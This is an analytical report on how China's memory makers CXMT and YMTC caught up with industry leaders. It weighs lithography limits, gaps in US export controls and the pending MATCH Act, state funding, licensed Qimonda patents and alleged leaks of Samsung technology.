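Zhang and Tao (2026), in *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production*, give CXMT's own figures for its newest process. The strips of silicon that hold the transistors have a half-pitch of 11.95 nm, so their pitch is 23.9 nm, and CXMT makes them by self-aligned quadruple patterning. This works as follows:

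1. Print lines at four times the final pitch: 4 × 23.9 = 95.6 nm, which a DUV machine can do in one exposure.
2. Coat the sides of each line with a thin film and remove the line itself. Two thin walls remain where there was one line, so the pitch falls to 47.8 nm.
3. Use those walls as the new lines and repeat. The pitch falls to 23.9 nm.

The thickness of the film sets the spacing, so this part depends on deposition and etching. If the film is slightly too thick or thin, the gaps alternate between wide and narrow, a fault called pitch walking. The maker also has to cut the long strips into short pieces, which requires another precisely placed printed pattern. SemiWiki calls the line-making straightforward for a regular array and the cuts harder, but suggests that one diagonal cut pattern, which DUV can print, might serve all the rows. It preferred this route to EUV for strips at a 28 nm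 pitch, because random variation in EUV exposure would damage the pattern. For the wiring around the array, a similar method could take DUV down to a pitch of about 37 nm, according to another SemiWiki article.

Micron showed that this works in volume production. TechInsights' *Micron D1α, '14 nm'! The Most Advanced Node Ever on DRAM!* found that Micron had shipped 1α chips since the end of 2020 using only DUV, although Samsung had already started using EUV. Micron's chips held 0.315 gigabits per square millimetre, then the highest density of any DRAM. Node labels are loose, however. TechInsights calls Micron's node 14 nm, but the 6F² formula gives its cell an F of 16.7 nm. That makes Micron's cell larger than the 1,536 square nanometres calculated earlier for CXMT's 16 nm cell. The CXMT figure is probably too small, since CXMT's DDR5 chip is less dense than Micron's.

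Micron could have used EUV but thought it was the worse option. Tom's Hardware reported in 2021 that the company judged EUV machines too expensive, with uneven line widths and little saving in production time because they processed wafers more slowly than DUV machines. Micron planned to use no EUV until 1δ, three generations later. According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron Unveils 1β (1-beta) DRAM Process Node, LPDDR5X-8500 Memory*, 1β was the last node it made without EUV. It moved to EUV at 1γ, one generation sooner than planned, as TechInsights' *Micron D1γ 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM* confirmed.

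So there is a precedent for making CXMT's fifth generation, which matches 1α, and the one after that without EUV. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had all switched to EUV by 1γ, and no one has mass-produced DRAM at that level without it. Choe wrote in December 2022 that future DRAM, like logic, had "no choice" but to use EUV. If Choe meant the next generation or two, Micron's 1β was a counterexample, but the claim looks stronger for 1γ and later generations.

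According to *EUV based multi-patterning schemes for advanced DRAM nodes* (2022), a conference paper, makers would have to explore multiple patterning even with EUV once capacitor patterns went below a 32 nm pitch. The leaders would then pay for both expensive EUV machines and extra patterning steps.

### What the extra steps cost

An ordinary printed layer requires a coating of light-sensitive resist, an exposure, development, an etch and a clean. Quadruple patterning keeps the single exposure but adds at least six steps: two film depositions, two etches that leave only the side walls, and two removals of the old lines. Each cut then needs its own exposure. Any added step can leave a particle or a misshapen line, and the added exposures can also be slightly misaligned.

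Chipmakers do not usually publish the loss for each step, but small losses add up. If each step spoiled 0.1% of the chips, six steps on each of ten layers would spoil about 6% of output (1 − 0.999⁶⁰), and two hundred extra steps would spoil 18%. The added steps also take up machine time, so a plant without EUV needs more deposition and etching tools to finish the same number of wafers. The best of those tools are American, Japanese or Dutch, so a plant that lacks EUV can also run short of etching tools.

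Memory makers can tolerate some defects because they build spare rows and columns of cells into each chip and switch them in for faulty ones. Processors have spare parts only where duplicating them is practical, mostly in the cache.

### Why logic is harder

The lines in a logic chip connect millions of different circuits, so their lengths, gaps and positions vary across the chip and from one design to the next. Pitch division still produces the regular lines, but cutting them to match the design takes many more exposures. A logic chip also has several layers of tightly spaced wiring that must each be patterned this way, and an alignment error in one layer leaves less room for error in the next.

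TSMC made its first 7 nm chips in 2018 with DUV alone. It used EUV on a few layers in later 7 nm-class versions and on more than ten at 5 nm. SMIC has to replace each EUV exposure with several DUV ones, which raises its costs.

| | 3D NAND | DRAM | Advanced logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How makers add density | More layers | Smaller cells | Smaller transistors and wiring |
| Fine pitch | 39 nm (YMTC, 232 layers) | 23.9 nm (CXMT, fifth generation) | About 28 nm (wiring in TSMC's 5 nm process) |
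| Pattern | Identical holes and lines | Identical lines, cut into short pieces | Varies with the design |
| Hardest steps | Deposition and deep etching | Patterning, capacitors, control transistors | Patterning and aligning many layers |
| Leaders' use of EUV | Not needed | Samsung from about 2020, Micron from 1γ | A few layers at 7 nm class, more than ten at 5 nm |

CXMT's finest lines are closer together than the wiring in TSMC's 5 nm process (middle column), so "lighter need for fine lithography" is a poor description of DRAM.

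### Testing the explanation

If lithography determined the pace of catch-up, NAND should have caught up first, then DRAM, then logic. DRAM progress should also slow below about 15 nm, as multiple patterning becomes more expensive.

| Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NAND catches up first | YMTC went from about five years behind to level between 2018 and 2022 | Right |
| DRAM comes next | CXMT gained market share but stayed five to six years behind by node | Half right |
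| Logic comes last | SMIC's lag grew from about four years at 7 nm to more than six at 5 nm | Right |
| DRAM slows below about 15 nm | CXMT's fifth generation arrived on schedule; its yield is unknown | Not so far |

The DRAM result is the strongest evidence against the explanation. Micron was shipping 1α chips made with DUV at the end of 2020, and CXMT reached the equivalent in September 2026. A lack of EUV can't account for the gap of more than five years, because Micron did not use EUV either. Other things held CXMT back, probably including its late start, its trouble with high-k metal gates and its inexperienced workforce. A lack of EUV also can't explain why SMIC's first 7 nm chips came about four years after TSMC made its own with DUV, though it does explain why SMIC's lag has grown since then.

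CXMT's fifth generation also shows no slowdown in density gains yet. The company says it gets at least 50% more dies from each wafer than with the fourth generation. Nordqvist (2026), in *CXMT says its G5 memory platform has entered mass production*, adds that CXMT measured this for an 8-gigabit chip and counted gross dies, which include those that don't work. CXMT's DDR5 chip stores 0.239 gigabits per square millimetre, so a 50% gain would give about 0.36. Micron's 1α reached 0.315, and its advertised 35% gain at 1β would bring that to about 0.43. CXMT would therefore be slightly past 1α, much as Wang and colleagues assumed.

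Company figures of this kind tend to overstate the gain. Micron advertised a 40% gain for 1α, but TechInsights measured about 28% between two chips. No independent teardown of CXMT's new chip has appeared, and any harm from multiple patterning would appear in yield, which CXMT has not disclosed. Wang and colleagues expected that CXMT could make the fifth generation without EUV, but with lower yields and a harder ramp. They also noted that CXMT could make up for lost chips by running more wafers, so even a slowdown might not be visible in its output.

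If the explanation is right, the slowdown should come two generations from now, at the equivalent of 1γ. But by then CXMT may have less need for fine lithography. Its 4F² cell would save area without finer lines, and stacking DRAM cells in layers would save even more. 권 reports that YMTC, which also wants to enter the DRAM market, might use its bonding skills to develop 3D DRAM.

NAND raises a different difficulty because the October 2022 rules restricted the tools that set its pace. Li lists etching at high aspect ratios and at low temperatures among the technologies still under US control. YMTC did not need EUV, so the restrictions on EUV did not hold it back, but it was still exposed to those on etching tools. Consistent with this, YMTC closed the gap while it could still buy American etchers, and its density has grown more slowly since. 未尽研究's *长江存储IPO，会是“王者归来”序章吗* (2026), an article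 on the Chinese business site Huxiu, also describes the 2022 controls as interrupting YMTC's progress.

DRAM depends on etching too. CXMT's new capacitors are 45 times as deep as they are wide, a ratio not far below that of one deck of YMTC's 232-layer chip. An explanation based only on lithography would leave this out and would wrongly imply that DRAM makers could get around the controls just by buying DUV machines.

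The lithography explanation fits HBM worst. CXMT makes HBM3 on the same fourth-generation process it uses to make DDR5 in volume, so lithography hinders HBM3 no more than DDR5. Yet its HBM lags badly because die yields are low and CXMT is inexperienced in stacking.

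## What the export controls did and did not reach

CXMT ran about 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 and about 265,000 at the end of 2025, although American rules restricted the equipment it could buy for most of that time. One argument is that the rules left enough openings for memory makers to keep buying what they needed. Another is that the rules sped up Chinese toolmaking by giving local suppliers customers who could no longer buy American. A third is that YMTC and CXMT would be further ahead without the rules. All three could be partly true, since rules with gaps can still delay a company by two years and push it towards local suppliers. Weighing them starts with what the rules covered at each date, because they changed after October 2022.

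### How the rules for memory changed

| Date | Government | Change that matters for memory |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for immersion DUV lithography and other advanced chipmaking machines |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for the newest immersion DUV machines |
| October 2023 | United States | More types of chipmaking machine need a licence for China |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Licences for older immersion DUV machines |
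| December 2024 | United States | Controls on HBM; a numerical definition of advanced DRAM; 140 additions to the Entity List |
| January 2025 | United States | A wider definition of advanced DRAM; controls on some foreign-made tools going to DRAM plants |

Japan and the Netherlands joined the American controls, as TrendForce had expected in December 2022, but they required licences rather than banning sales. The Next Web reported in April 2026 that ASML was still selling immersion machines in China.

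The most consequential change for CXMT was a correction to the definition of restricted DRAM. The October 2022 rule covered DRAM at "18 nm half-pitch or less" without saying how to measure it. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) replaced that phrase with two numerical limits, covering chips with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Six weeks later, BIS (2025) changed the limits to 0.0026 and 0.20. The bureau explained that the first numbers came from an industry roadmap's theoretical model, and that real 18 nm chips were less dense than the model assumed.

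CXMT's 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, at 0.239 gigabits per square millimetre, falls between the two density limits. Its cell size probably does too:

- by the 6F² formula, the December limit is close to the ideal 18 nm cell of 1,944 square nanometres;
- the January limit, 2,600 square nanometres, is the ideal cell at about 20.8 nm;
- if cells fill as much of CXMT's chip as they fill of Micron's 1α chip, CXMT's cell measures about 1,672 × 0.315 ÷ 0.239 ≈ 2,200 square nanometres.

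The cell estimate is the less certain of the two. If cells took up about 14% less of CXMT's chip than of Micron's, CXMT's cell would already have been small enough to fall under the December rule. Still, a supplier who read "18 nm" by the roadmap's formula between 2022 and 2024 could have concluded in good faith that CXMT's newest process was not covered, even though TechInsights called it 16 nm. BIS acknowledged that the new numbers covered DRAM plants that the December wording had missed, but it did not name the plants.

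The new limits may not cover CXMT's older process. TechInsights found that the DDR5 cell was about 20% smaller than the previous generation's, which suggests that the older chips held roughly 0.19 gigabits per square millimetre, just under the limit. If so, a plant that ran only the older process could still buy ordinary American machines without a licence.

BIS also added a test for HBM, which a die meets if it has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias. The rule now covers a plant that makes dies for stacking even if its DRAM process is old.

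### The rules on HBM and foreign-made machines

The December 2024 rule restricted HBM for the first time. It covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, including memory made outside the United States, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). An HBM3E stack that moves 1.2 terabytes per second would escape the rule only if it covered more than 600 square millimetres, several times the size of a real stack. The rule cut Chinese AI chip designers off from legal supplies of the Korean HBM they mainly relied on, which gave CXMT customers for HBM that would otherwise have been uncompetitive.

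BIS made the rule effective on 2 December but did not require compliance with the HBM and DRAM provisions until 31 December, which gave buyers four weeks to take delivery.

The United States can also control goods made abroad, through "foreign direct product" rules that cover items produced with American technology, software or tools. In January 2025 BIS applied one of these rules to a range of foreign-made chipmaking machines going to any Chinese plant that makes advanced logic or DRAM, whether or not the plant's owner is on the Entity List. One American-made chip inside a machine puts it under the rule. However, the licence requirement does not apply to suppliers in certain partner countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, the two most important foreign sources of machines.

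BIS did not extend this provision to NAND plants. The January 2025 change therefore did not affect YMTC's purchases of foreign-made machines, even though YMTC is on the Entity List. It tightened the rules for CXMT's advanced plants, though CXMT is probably not on the list. The common summary that Washington was strict with YMTC and lenient with CXMT fits 2023 and 2024 better than the period since.

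### How far gaps explain the growth

CXMT must have bought most of the machines for its expansion after the export controls took effect in October 2022. To reach 265,000 wafers a month from stockpiled machines alone, it would have needed enough equipment in storage for about 195,000 wafers a month, almost three times its capacity at the time. TrendForce judged then that CXMT had not bought enough even for its existing plans.

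CXMT's purchases of HBM equipment are a clearer case of buying ahead of the controls. The company reportedly began buying in the third quarter of 2024, three to six months before BIS required compliance with the new rules. The timing is consistent with CXMT anticipating the rules, although it also had an ordinary commercial reason to start then.

CXMT's capacity growth did not visibly slow after the January 2025 tightening. Estimates put its capacity at 70,000 wafers a month in 2022, 200,000 in 2024 and 320,000 in July 2026, so monthly capacity grew by about 65,000 wafers a year before the change and about 80,000 a year after it. The apparent acceleration means little, because the estimates come from different firms and machines delivered in 2024 may have started running in 2025. But if the tightening had cut off CXMT's supplies, growth should have clearly slowed by mid-2026.

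YMTC was put on the Entity List and CXMT was not. CXMT's capacity nearly quadrupled between 2022 and 2025, while YMTC's rose by about half between 2022 and August 2026. This difference favours the gap argument, but it has at least two other explanations. A NAND maker can raise output by adding layers on the wafers it already processes, as YMTC did, whereas a DRAM maker depends more on new wafer capacity. YMTC's 2023 loss also exceeded its revenue, which would have discouraged expansion under any export rules.

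A strict listing did not stop YMTC from adding capacity. Its capacity ended up at least 40,000 wafers a month above Yole Group's forecast, so it found machines for the difference, from storage, from Japan and Europe, or from Chinese suppliers. How many came from each source matters a great deal for the toolmaker argument.

### Whether the controls built up Chinese toolmakers

Makers of etching and deposition machines improve them by watching them run in a working plant, finding out why wafers fail and changing the design. Before the controls, Chinese memory makers had little reason to help domestic toolmakers do this, because a worse machine lowers yield on every wafer it processes and Lam Research or Applied Materials would sell them a better one. Once those suppliers need licences that BIS expects to refuse, the alternative to a Chinese machine is no machine, so the memory maker accepts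 the Chinese one.

A buyer who remembers what happened to Fujian Jinhua may also choose a Chinese machine while the foreign one is still legal, for fear of losing service.

There is good evidence that US policymakers believe the equipment restrictions are encouraging China to develop its own chipmaking equipment industry. BIS wrote in December 2024 that China was responding to the restrictions by funding its own toolmakers and building extra plants. In the same package, according to BIS slides, it added 140 organisations to the Entity List, some of them to impair their ability to make chipmaking machines. This suggests that BIS thought those companies could make progress.

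The evidence that the controls caused the growth is weaker. Clarke reported an almost tenfold rise in Chinese toolmakers' sales, which works out at 39 to 47% a year, but nearly all of it came before the October 2022 rules. Some of the rise may reflect earlier shocks such as the Jinhua ban, but state policy and a boom in Chinese plant construction also contributed. The toolmaker argument holds for the 2022 controls only if sales to plants such as YMTC's sped up afterwards or moved into harder process steps.

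CXMT told investors in its draft prospectus that its listing would help Chinese makers of equipment, parts and materials develop alongside it. This shows what the company wants regulators and shareholders to hear, but it is not evidence of how well the Chinese equipment works.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that a new American bill, the MATCH Act, would speed up China's development of competing technology. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited Reuters for the remark. Dassen may well be right, but ASML had an obvious interest in making this argument because it expected China to provide about 20% of its sales that year.

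That 20% also limits the argument, because four years after the first rules Chinese plants were still buying a great deal of Dutch lithography equipment. ASML's chief executive expected continued plant construction in China to support demand in 2027 and beyond. Chinese tools have probably replaced foreign ones most in etching and deposition, where Naura already had large orders from YMTC, and least in lithography.

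### How much further ahead the firms might be

The argument that the controls slowed catch-up depends on an estimate of what would have happened without them. For YMTC, the closest thing to one is TrendForce's forecast, made before the controls, that bit output would grow 60% in 2023. The final forecast, a 7% fall, implies 42% less output that year than the earlier forecast (0.93 ÷ 1.60 = 0.58).

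Most of that difference can't be attributed to the controls. TrendForce's first cut, from 60% to 18%, came during the price collapse, which also hurt rivals that faced no sanctions. The second cut, from 18% to −7%, is better evidence of their effect because it accompanied the Entity List decision, when the slump was already well known. By TrendForce's estimates, the listing reduced YMTC's 2023 output by about a fifth (0.93 ÷ 1.18 = 0.79). But this compares one forecast with another, and YMTC's later market share suggests that the forecast 7% fall was too pessimistic.

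The 60% figure may also have been too high from the start. It was based on the assumption of a normal market and possibly new foreign customers, and TrendForce's memory division had already overestimated Chinese DRAM makers in 2018.

Taken at face value, the baseline undermines the argument that the controls slowed YMTC. In August 2022 TrendForce expected world NAND output to grow 32.1% in 2023. If the 60% forecast for YMTC dates from about the same time, it had YMTC outgrowing the market by 21% (1.60 ÷ 1.321 = 1.21). At that pace every year, YMTC's share of the world's bits would have risen from 5 or 6% at the end of 2022 to about 10 to 12% by the second quarter of 2026. Counterpoint's estimates for that quarter are 14% and 16.5%. One year's forecast is a poor guide to three and a half years, and YMTC gained share partly because rivals held back investment after the slump. Still, any use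 of the 60% forecast to measure the controls' effect needs to account for YMTC having since overtaken it.

Micron, a rival that faced no sanctions, is a better baseline for technology. Its density rose 44% between its 232-layer and 276-layer chips. The same gain would have raised YMTC's density from 15.03 to about 21.6 gigabits per square millimetre. TechInsights measured more than 20, a shortfall of 7% at most. This estimate of the damage is small, but it covers only density, not yield, cost or the chips YMTC might have sold to Apple. It also stops in early 2025, and YMTC's delay in reaching 300 layers may turn out to be the larger effect.

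No such comparison works for CXMT. Its lag behind the leaders has stayed at five to six years by node, so it has developed new processes about as fast as they did at the same stage. Without the controls it might have moved faster, as YMTC did before 2022, but CXMT also had problems of its own, such as an inexperienced workforce. The controls plausibly slowed CXMT, but there is almost no evidence of how much.

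### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would close most of the gaps described above. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it on 2 April 2026 and senators from both parties introduced a companion bill six days later, The Next Web reported. Rep. Goodlander's office's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a summary by one of its sponsors, lists the main provisions:

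- Controls on key machines would apply across China, including at plants making older chips. The list would include at least immersion DUV lithography and cryogenic etching, which cuts deep holes at very low temperatures.
- Every plant that CXMT or YMTC runs would face restrictions similar to the Entity List's, whatever it makes.
- Allied governments would get a deadline to adopt matching controls, with a waiver if talks need more time.

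The second provision would end the plant-by-plant treatment that CXMT has relied on. The sponsors presumably chose machines that Chinese suppliers cannot yet replace. The version introduced in the U.S. Congress also listed the Chinese toolmakers Naura, AMEC and Piotech among the companies of concern. A substitute put before a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) later in April would have government agencies identify the key machines and plants within 90 days and repeat the review each year for five years.

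The MATCH Act's prospects changed several times during the year. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Banks's office, reported that the Act would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips. In August, according to Semafor, the White House opposed all three. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, wrote that the Act had looked unlikely to pass until a scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips weakened the company's chief executive's influence in Washington.

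Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to add them to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had softened the terms. Allies would have 150 days to align their controls, and companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas the first draft had banned servicing outright. The MATCH Act was not law on 4 December. Reiners notes that even if it passes, the White House will have discretion over how strictly to apply it.

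Analysts already disagree about what the MATCH Act would do. 고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, reported the view that it would delay CXMT's and YMTC's upgrades and expansion, helping Samsung and SK Hynix keep their lead, but would also burden the Korean companies' plants in China. Dassen's prediction concerns a longer period, so both could come true.

### Evidence that would tell the arguments apart

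If the act passes, it will provide a better test than anything since 2022, because forecasters have already published detailed capacity figures for CXMT, including SemiAnalysis's 500,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028. These forecasts are a stronger baseline than TrendForce's 60% because several firms made them separately and they cover more than one year.

The 2028 figure will be more informative than the 2027 one, because stockpiling could hide the act's effect through 2027. If the defence bill became law at the end of December, the 150 days would run until about the end of May 2027. CXMT has known about the proposal since April 2026, so it could have more than a year to stock up on machines. If it then fell well short of 500,000 in 2028 while memory prices stayed high, that would support the argument that gaps in the controls allowed its earlier growth, and would show that tight enough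 controls can slow memory production. If it reached 500,000 on schedule and Washington had enforced the act, that would suggest that Chinese tools had made this possible.

The most direct evidence on Chinese tools would be the output of a production line without American machines. YMTC's third Wuhan plant is the most likely place to find it, because YMTC has needed a licence for every American item since December 2022. If the plant reaches full capacity quickly and gets as many bits from each wafer as the older lines at a similar cost, that would strongly support the toolmaker argument if most of the machines were Chinese, or support the gap argument if they came mainly from Japan and the Netherlands. Low yields or long delays would support the slowdown argument, especially if Micron or Kioxia got a comparable plant running faster.

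The useful figure is the Chinese share of machines at each process step, together with the yield. An overall share would not be enough, because a line could contain mostly Chinese machines by number and still depend on ASML for every printed layer or on Lam Research for the deep holes. Import records would also help. A surge of chipmaking machines into Hubei and Anhui, the two companies' home provinces, just before each deadline would show how much of the later growth came from buying early.

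## State money, licensed patents, hired engineers and the price cycle

Economic factors explain how CXMT paid for its plants and how a company that had never made DRAM in 2016 was selling it three years later, which lithography and gaps in the export controls don't. Local governments paid for years of losses, and the technology came from a bankrupt German company and from engineers who had worked for CXMT's rivals. Customers could also use CXMT's DRAM in place of Samsung's. Then, in the second half of 2025, a shortage turned the losses into profits. This is the most direct answer to IC Insights' argument that the leaders' money and experience would keep Chinese firms out.

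### Who paid for the losses

Zhu Yiming, the founder of the chip designer GigaDevice, and the Hefei city government launched CXMT in 2016 as the "506" project. Wang and colleagues report that Hefei's investment vehicles put up 14.4 billion of the first phase's 18 billion yuan, or 80%. Their stakes shrank as others invested, but they never sold. Hefei used the same approach earlier with the display maker BOE and later with the electric-car maker NIO. The city also gathered suppliers around the plant, including a chip-packaging firm that gets more than 99% of its revenue from CXMT.

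By the end of 2025, after nearly a decade in business, CXMT had an accumulated deficit of about 36.65 billion yuan, or roughly $5 billion. That is about a fifth of the $26 billion Samsung planned to spend on chip plants and equipment in 2017. The deficit includes only the losses borne by the parent company's shareholders. The whole group lost 41.5 billion yuan from 2022 to mid-2025, according to its accounts, and outside investors in its plant companies bore about 7.4 billion of that.

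Private investors would probably not have been so patient. In February 2022, twenty investors bought new CXMT shares at 2.22 yuan each, for a total of about 18.6 billion yuan. When CXMT sold shares at 2.63 yuan in June 2025, the earlier buyers had a paper gain of 18% after more than three years, and the company was still losing money.

CXMT also kept building through the slump, according to its accounts. The book value of its plants and equipment rose from 68 billion yuan at the end of 2022 to 153 billion two years later. With depreciation added back, CXMT brought about 110 billion yuan of new plant into service, or $7 billion to $8 billion a year. In 2019, IC Insights had put CXMT's budget at $1.5 billion a year, when the three leaders averaged about $15 billion each. The gap had shrunk from ten to one to about two to one, although the comparison is rough because it sets CXMT's 2023–2024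 figure against the leaders' 2019 figure, which includes NAND.

CXMT could not have paid for its new plants itself. Its operations used up 9.2 billion yuan of cash in 2022 and 2023, before any spending on plants, and it spent about half of its revenue on research in both years. Operations brought in 6.9 billion yuan in 2024, far less than the new plants cost. Without outside money, IC Insights' prediction of commercial failure would probably have come true.

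The state's share of that money is harder to determine. Wang and colleagues treat CXMT's largest shareholder, a partnership with 21.67%, as belonging to Hefei, and put the combined stake of state vehicles at more than 30%. CXMT reports that neither the partnership nor CXMT itself has a controller. Wang and colleagues suspect that CXMT arranged its ownership this way to look less like a state company to export-control officials and foreign investors.

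YMTC's backing looks similar. China Daily's *China's YMTC files for IPO on STAR Market* (2026) names its largest shareholder, with 26.54%, as Hubei Changsheng, which belongs to the body that runs a development zone in Wuhan. Both phases of the national chip fund are also shareholders. YMTC's parent made its first annual profit in 2024, eight years after YMTC's founding, and CXMT made its first in 2025. The parent's accounts don't go back far enough to show what YMTC's first seven years cost.

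State money was not enough on its own. Fujian Jinhua had state money and a Taiwanese development partner, but its expansion stopped when American suppliers left. Hefei's support also had limits. A director nominated by one of its companies voted against more borrowing in 2023.

### A bankrupt company's designs

IC Insights made one exception to its 2017 forecast, for a Chinese start-up that formed a joint venture with a large memory maker. CXMT had no such joint venture, but it acquired much of what a partner would have provided.

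CXMT's designs came from Qimonda, once Europe's leading DRAM maker, which went bankrupt in January 2009. In June 2015 Polaris Innovations, a subsidiary of the Canadian patent-licensing firm WiLAN, bought about 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications for about 30 million euros. CXMT licensed a large set of them from Polaris in December 2019. Its executives have also said they obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. Shilov (2019), in *ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is Ramping up Chinese DRAM Using Qimonda IP*, guessed that CXMT had obtained the rights through Micron, which is inconsistent with the Polaris licence.

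CXMT launched its first chip in September 2019, three months before it signed the licence, so the licence mainly protected it from lawsuits over designs it was already using. Any technical help came from the documents and from former Qimonda staff.

The most valuable design was the buried word line. In a DRAM cell, a transistor connects the capacitor to the bit line, and the word line acts as the transistor's gate. Older designs ran the word line across the surface of the silicon, while Qimonda sank it into a trench. This helped in several ways:

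- The cell shrank from 8F² to 6F², which saves 25% of the area without printing finer lines.
- The current had a longer path around the trench, so less charge leaked away and the cell kept its data better.
- The word line interfered less with the bit line, which made the cell's small charge easier to read.

Qimonda had long put its capacitors in deep trenches, while its rivals stacked theirs above the transistors. Shortly before it failed, Qimonda developed a cell with a buried word line and a stacked capacitor, the combination that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron use today. CXMT thus inherited a design it could keep shrinking.

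But Qimonda's cell was a 46 nm design, and CXMT's first process was 19 nm. That layout at 19 nm fits nearly six times as many cells in the same area (46² ÷ 19² = 5.9). Qimonda closed years before anyone made DRAM that small, so CXMT could not have learned how to make it from Qimonda's documents.

### Hired engineers and the Korean trials

Some of the missing knowledge came from people CXMT hired. Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its predecessors and ran the development line for stacked capacitors, became a technical consultant in Hefei. Ping Er-xuan, who leads CXMT's assessment of future technology, had worked at Micron, SanDisk and Applied Materials. Qimonda had employed 400 to 500 engineers at a research centre in Xi'an. Tsinghua Unigroup bought the centre, but Wang and colleagues think CXMT benefited as individual engineers left. CXMT also recruited in Taiwan,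 and dozens of Koreans reportedly worked for it.

South Korean prosecutors say that some of the Koreans brought Samsung's secrets with them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that they had indicted ten people over DRAM technology leaked to CXMT. The courts have not finished with these cases:

| Defendant | Stage reached by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Former Samsung employee who handled equipment investment at CXMT | Convicted in April 2026 and sentenced to seven years; an appeal court cut this to five in October |
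| Former Samsung manager who was CXMT's first head of development | Sentenced to six years on appeal; the Supreme Court sent the case back in February 2026 |
| Six former CXMT employees, tried together | Prosecutors have asked for 3 to 15 years; verdict due on 17 February 2027 |
| Process engineer accused of copying Samsung's recipe by hand | Wanted by Interpol and believed to be in China |

Investigators found that the process engineer had copied details of Samsung's 18 nm process onto 12 notebook pages in September 2016, according to 채 (2026), *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, which summarises a JoongAng Ilbo report. CXMT had offered Korean engineers at least twice their previous pay after tax. The Supreme Court sent the manager's case back because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and disclosing the secrets, but it did not clear the manager.

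The convicted investment specialist denied everything at the first trial, but told the appeal court that CXMT's recipe was "100%" Samsung's, reasoning that CXMT would never have risked its 2018 investment of 1.5 trillion won (about $1 billion) on an unproven recipe. This testimony is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same witness claimed to know nothing about 18 nm technology and to have only "suspected" a leak, according to 이 (2026), *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*. The court also reduced the specialist's sentence partly for cooperation in the other trials.

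The argument about the investment also depends on what CXMT was buying. 채 describes CXMT as ordering all the machines for a target capacity at once, which would be reckless without a proven recipe. 진 (2026), in *'삼성 D램 기술 CXMT 유출 혐의' 2명, 징역 10년·7년 구형*, describes it as installing the minimum equipment for development and trial production, as a company would to finish a recipe.

Prosecutors also say CXMT's recipe grew from 536 steps to 615 after it hired another specialist, and 채 reports that investigators found photographs of Samsung's recipe on a seized server. Most of the other defendants say that they did not know anyone had taken the recipe illegally, and that former Samsung engineers rebuilt the process from their combined experience. The investment specialist said at the first trial that rebuilding it this way was possible, but told the appeal court that it was not.

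Chen and Hsiao report in *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT* that prosecutors estimate the leak cost Samsung about 5 trillion won ($3.56 billion) in revenue in 2024. That is more than CXMT's total revenue that year, about $3.3 billion, so the estimate can only be right if CXMT's sales also pushed down the price of Samsung's chips.

Even if the prosecutors are right about everything else, copying the recipe did not bring CXMT quick success. 채 dates its mass production of 18 nm DRAM to 2023, seven years after Samsung developed the process. CXMT still had to buy the machines and raise yields. Its DDR5 chip and the generation after it came later, and nobody in these trials has said that CXMT copied them. The leak could explain how CXMT got started, but it doesn't explain the company's progress since 2023 nearly as well.

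### Why a standard chip is easier to sell

JEDEC's standards define how a DDR5 or LPDDR5 chip must behave, so a phone or server maker can replace one company's chip with another's without redesigning the product. CXMT's sales depend on this interchangeability. Its five largest customers accounted for 60% to 74% of its main revenue between 2022 and mid-2025, and most of them were distributors, which supply firms such as Xiaomi, Lenovo and Tencent and need parts that many buyers can use.

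Customers of an advanced logic plant design each processor around the plant's rules and library of standard circuits, so they must redo much of the design work on a chip designed for TSMC's process before SMIC can make it. They have to commit that time and money before they know how well the new plant performs.

Memory buyers still test a newcomer's chips, and CXMT lists slow customer approval among the reasons for its losses. But even a leading buyer can approve a new supplier. Nikkei Asia reports that Apple finished verifying YMTC's NAND in 2022, six years after YMTC was founded, then shelved its plan to buy the chips because of political pressure in the United States.

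Standard products also make state money more useful. If two chips do the same job, a seller with higher costs can win orders by charging less, and its owners can cover the loss. CXMT was selling well below the world average price in mid-2025, partly because it sold older types of memory. Each discounted order gave its engineers more wafers to learn from. A discount helps a processor maker less, because a slower, hotter processor makes a phone worse.

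CXMT also had an advantage at home, where Wang and colleagues consider its sales "effectively guaranteed". Alibaba owns nearly 4% of the company and is one of its customers.

### What the shortage explains

Memory supply tightened from the third quarter of 2025 as spending on AI data centres surged, according to Caixin Global, and the three leading makers have said that much of their 2026 output is already sold. CXMT's revenue rose from about 30 billion yuan in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 50.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Wang and colleagues estimate that its bit shipments grew by 11% and its prices by about 57%. On those figures, revenue would have reached about 33 billion yuan at the old prices, so higher prices accounted for more than four-fifths of the increase.

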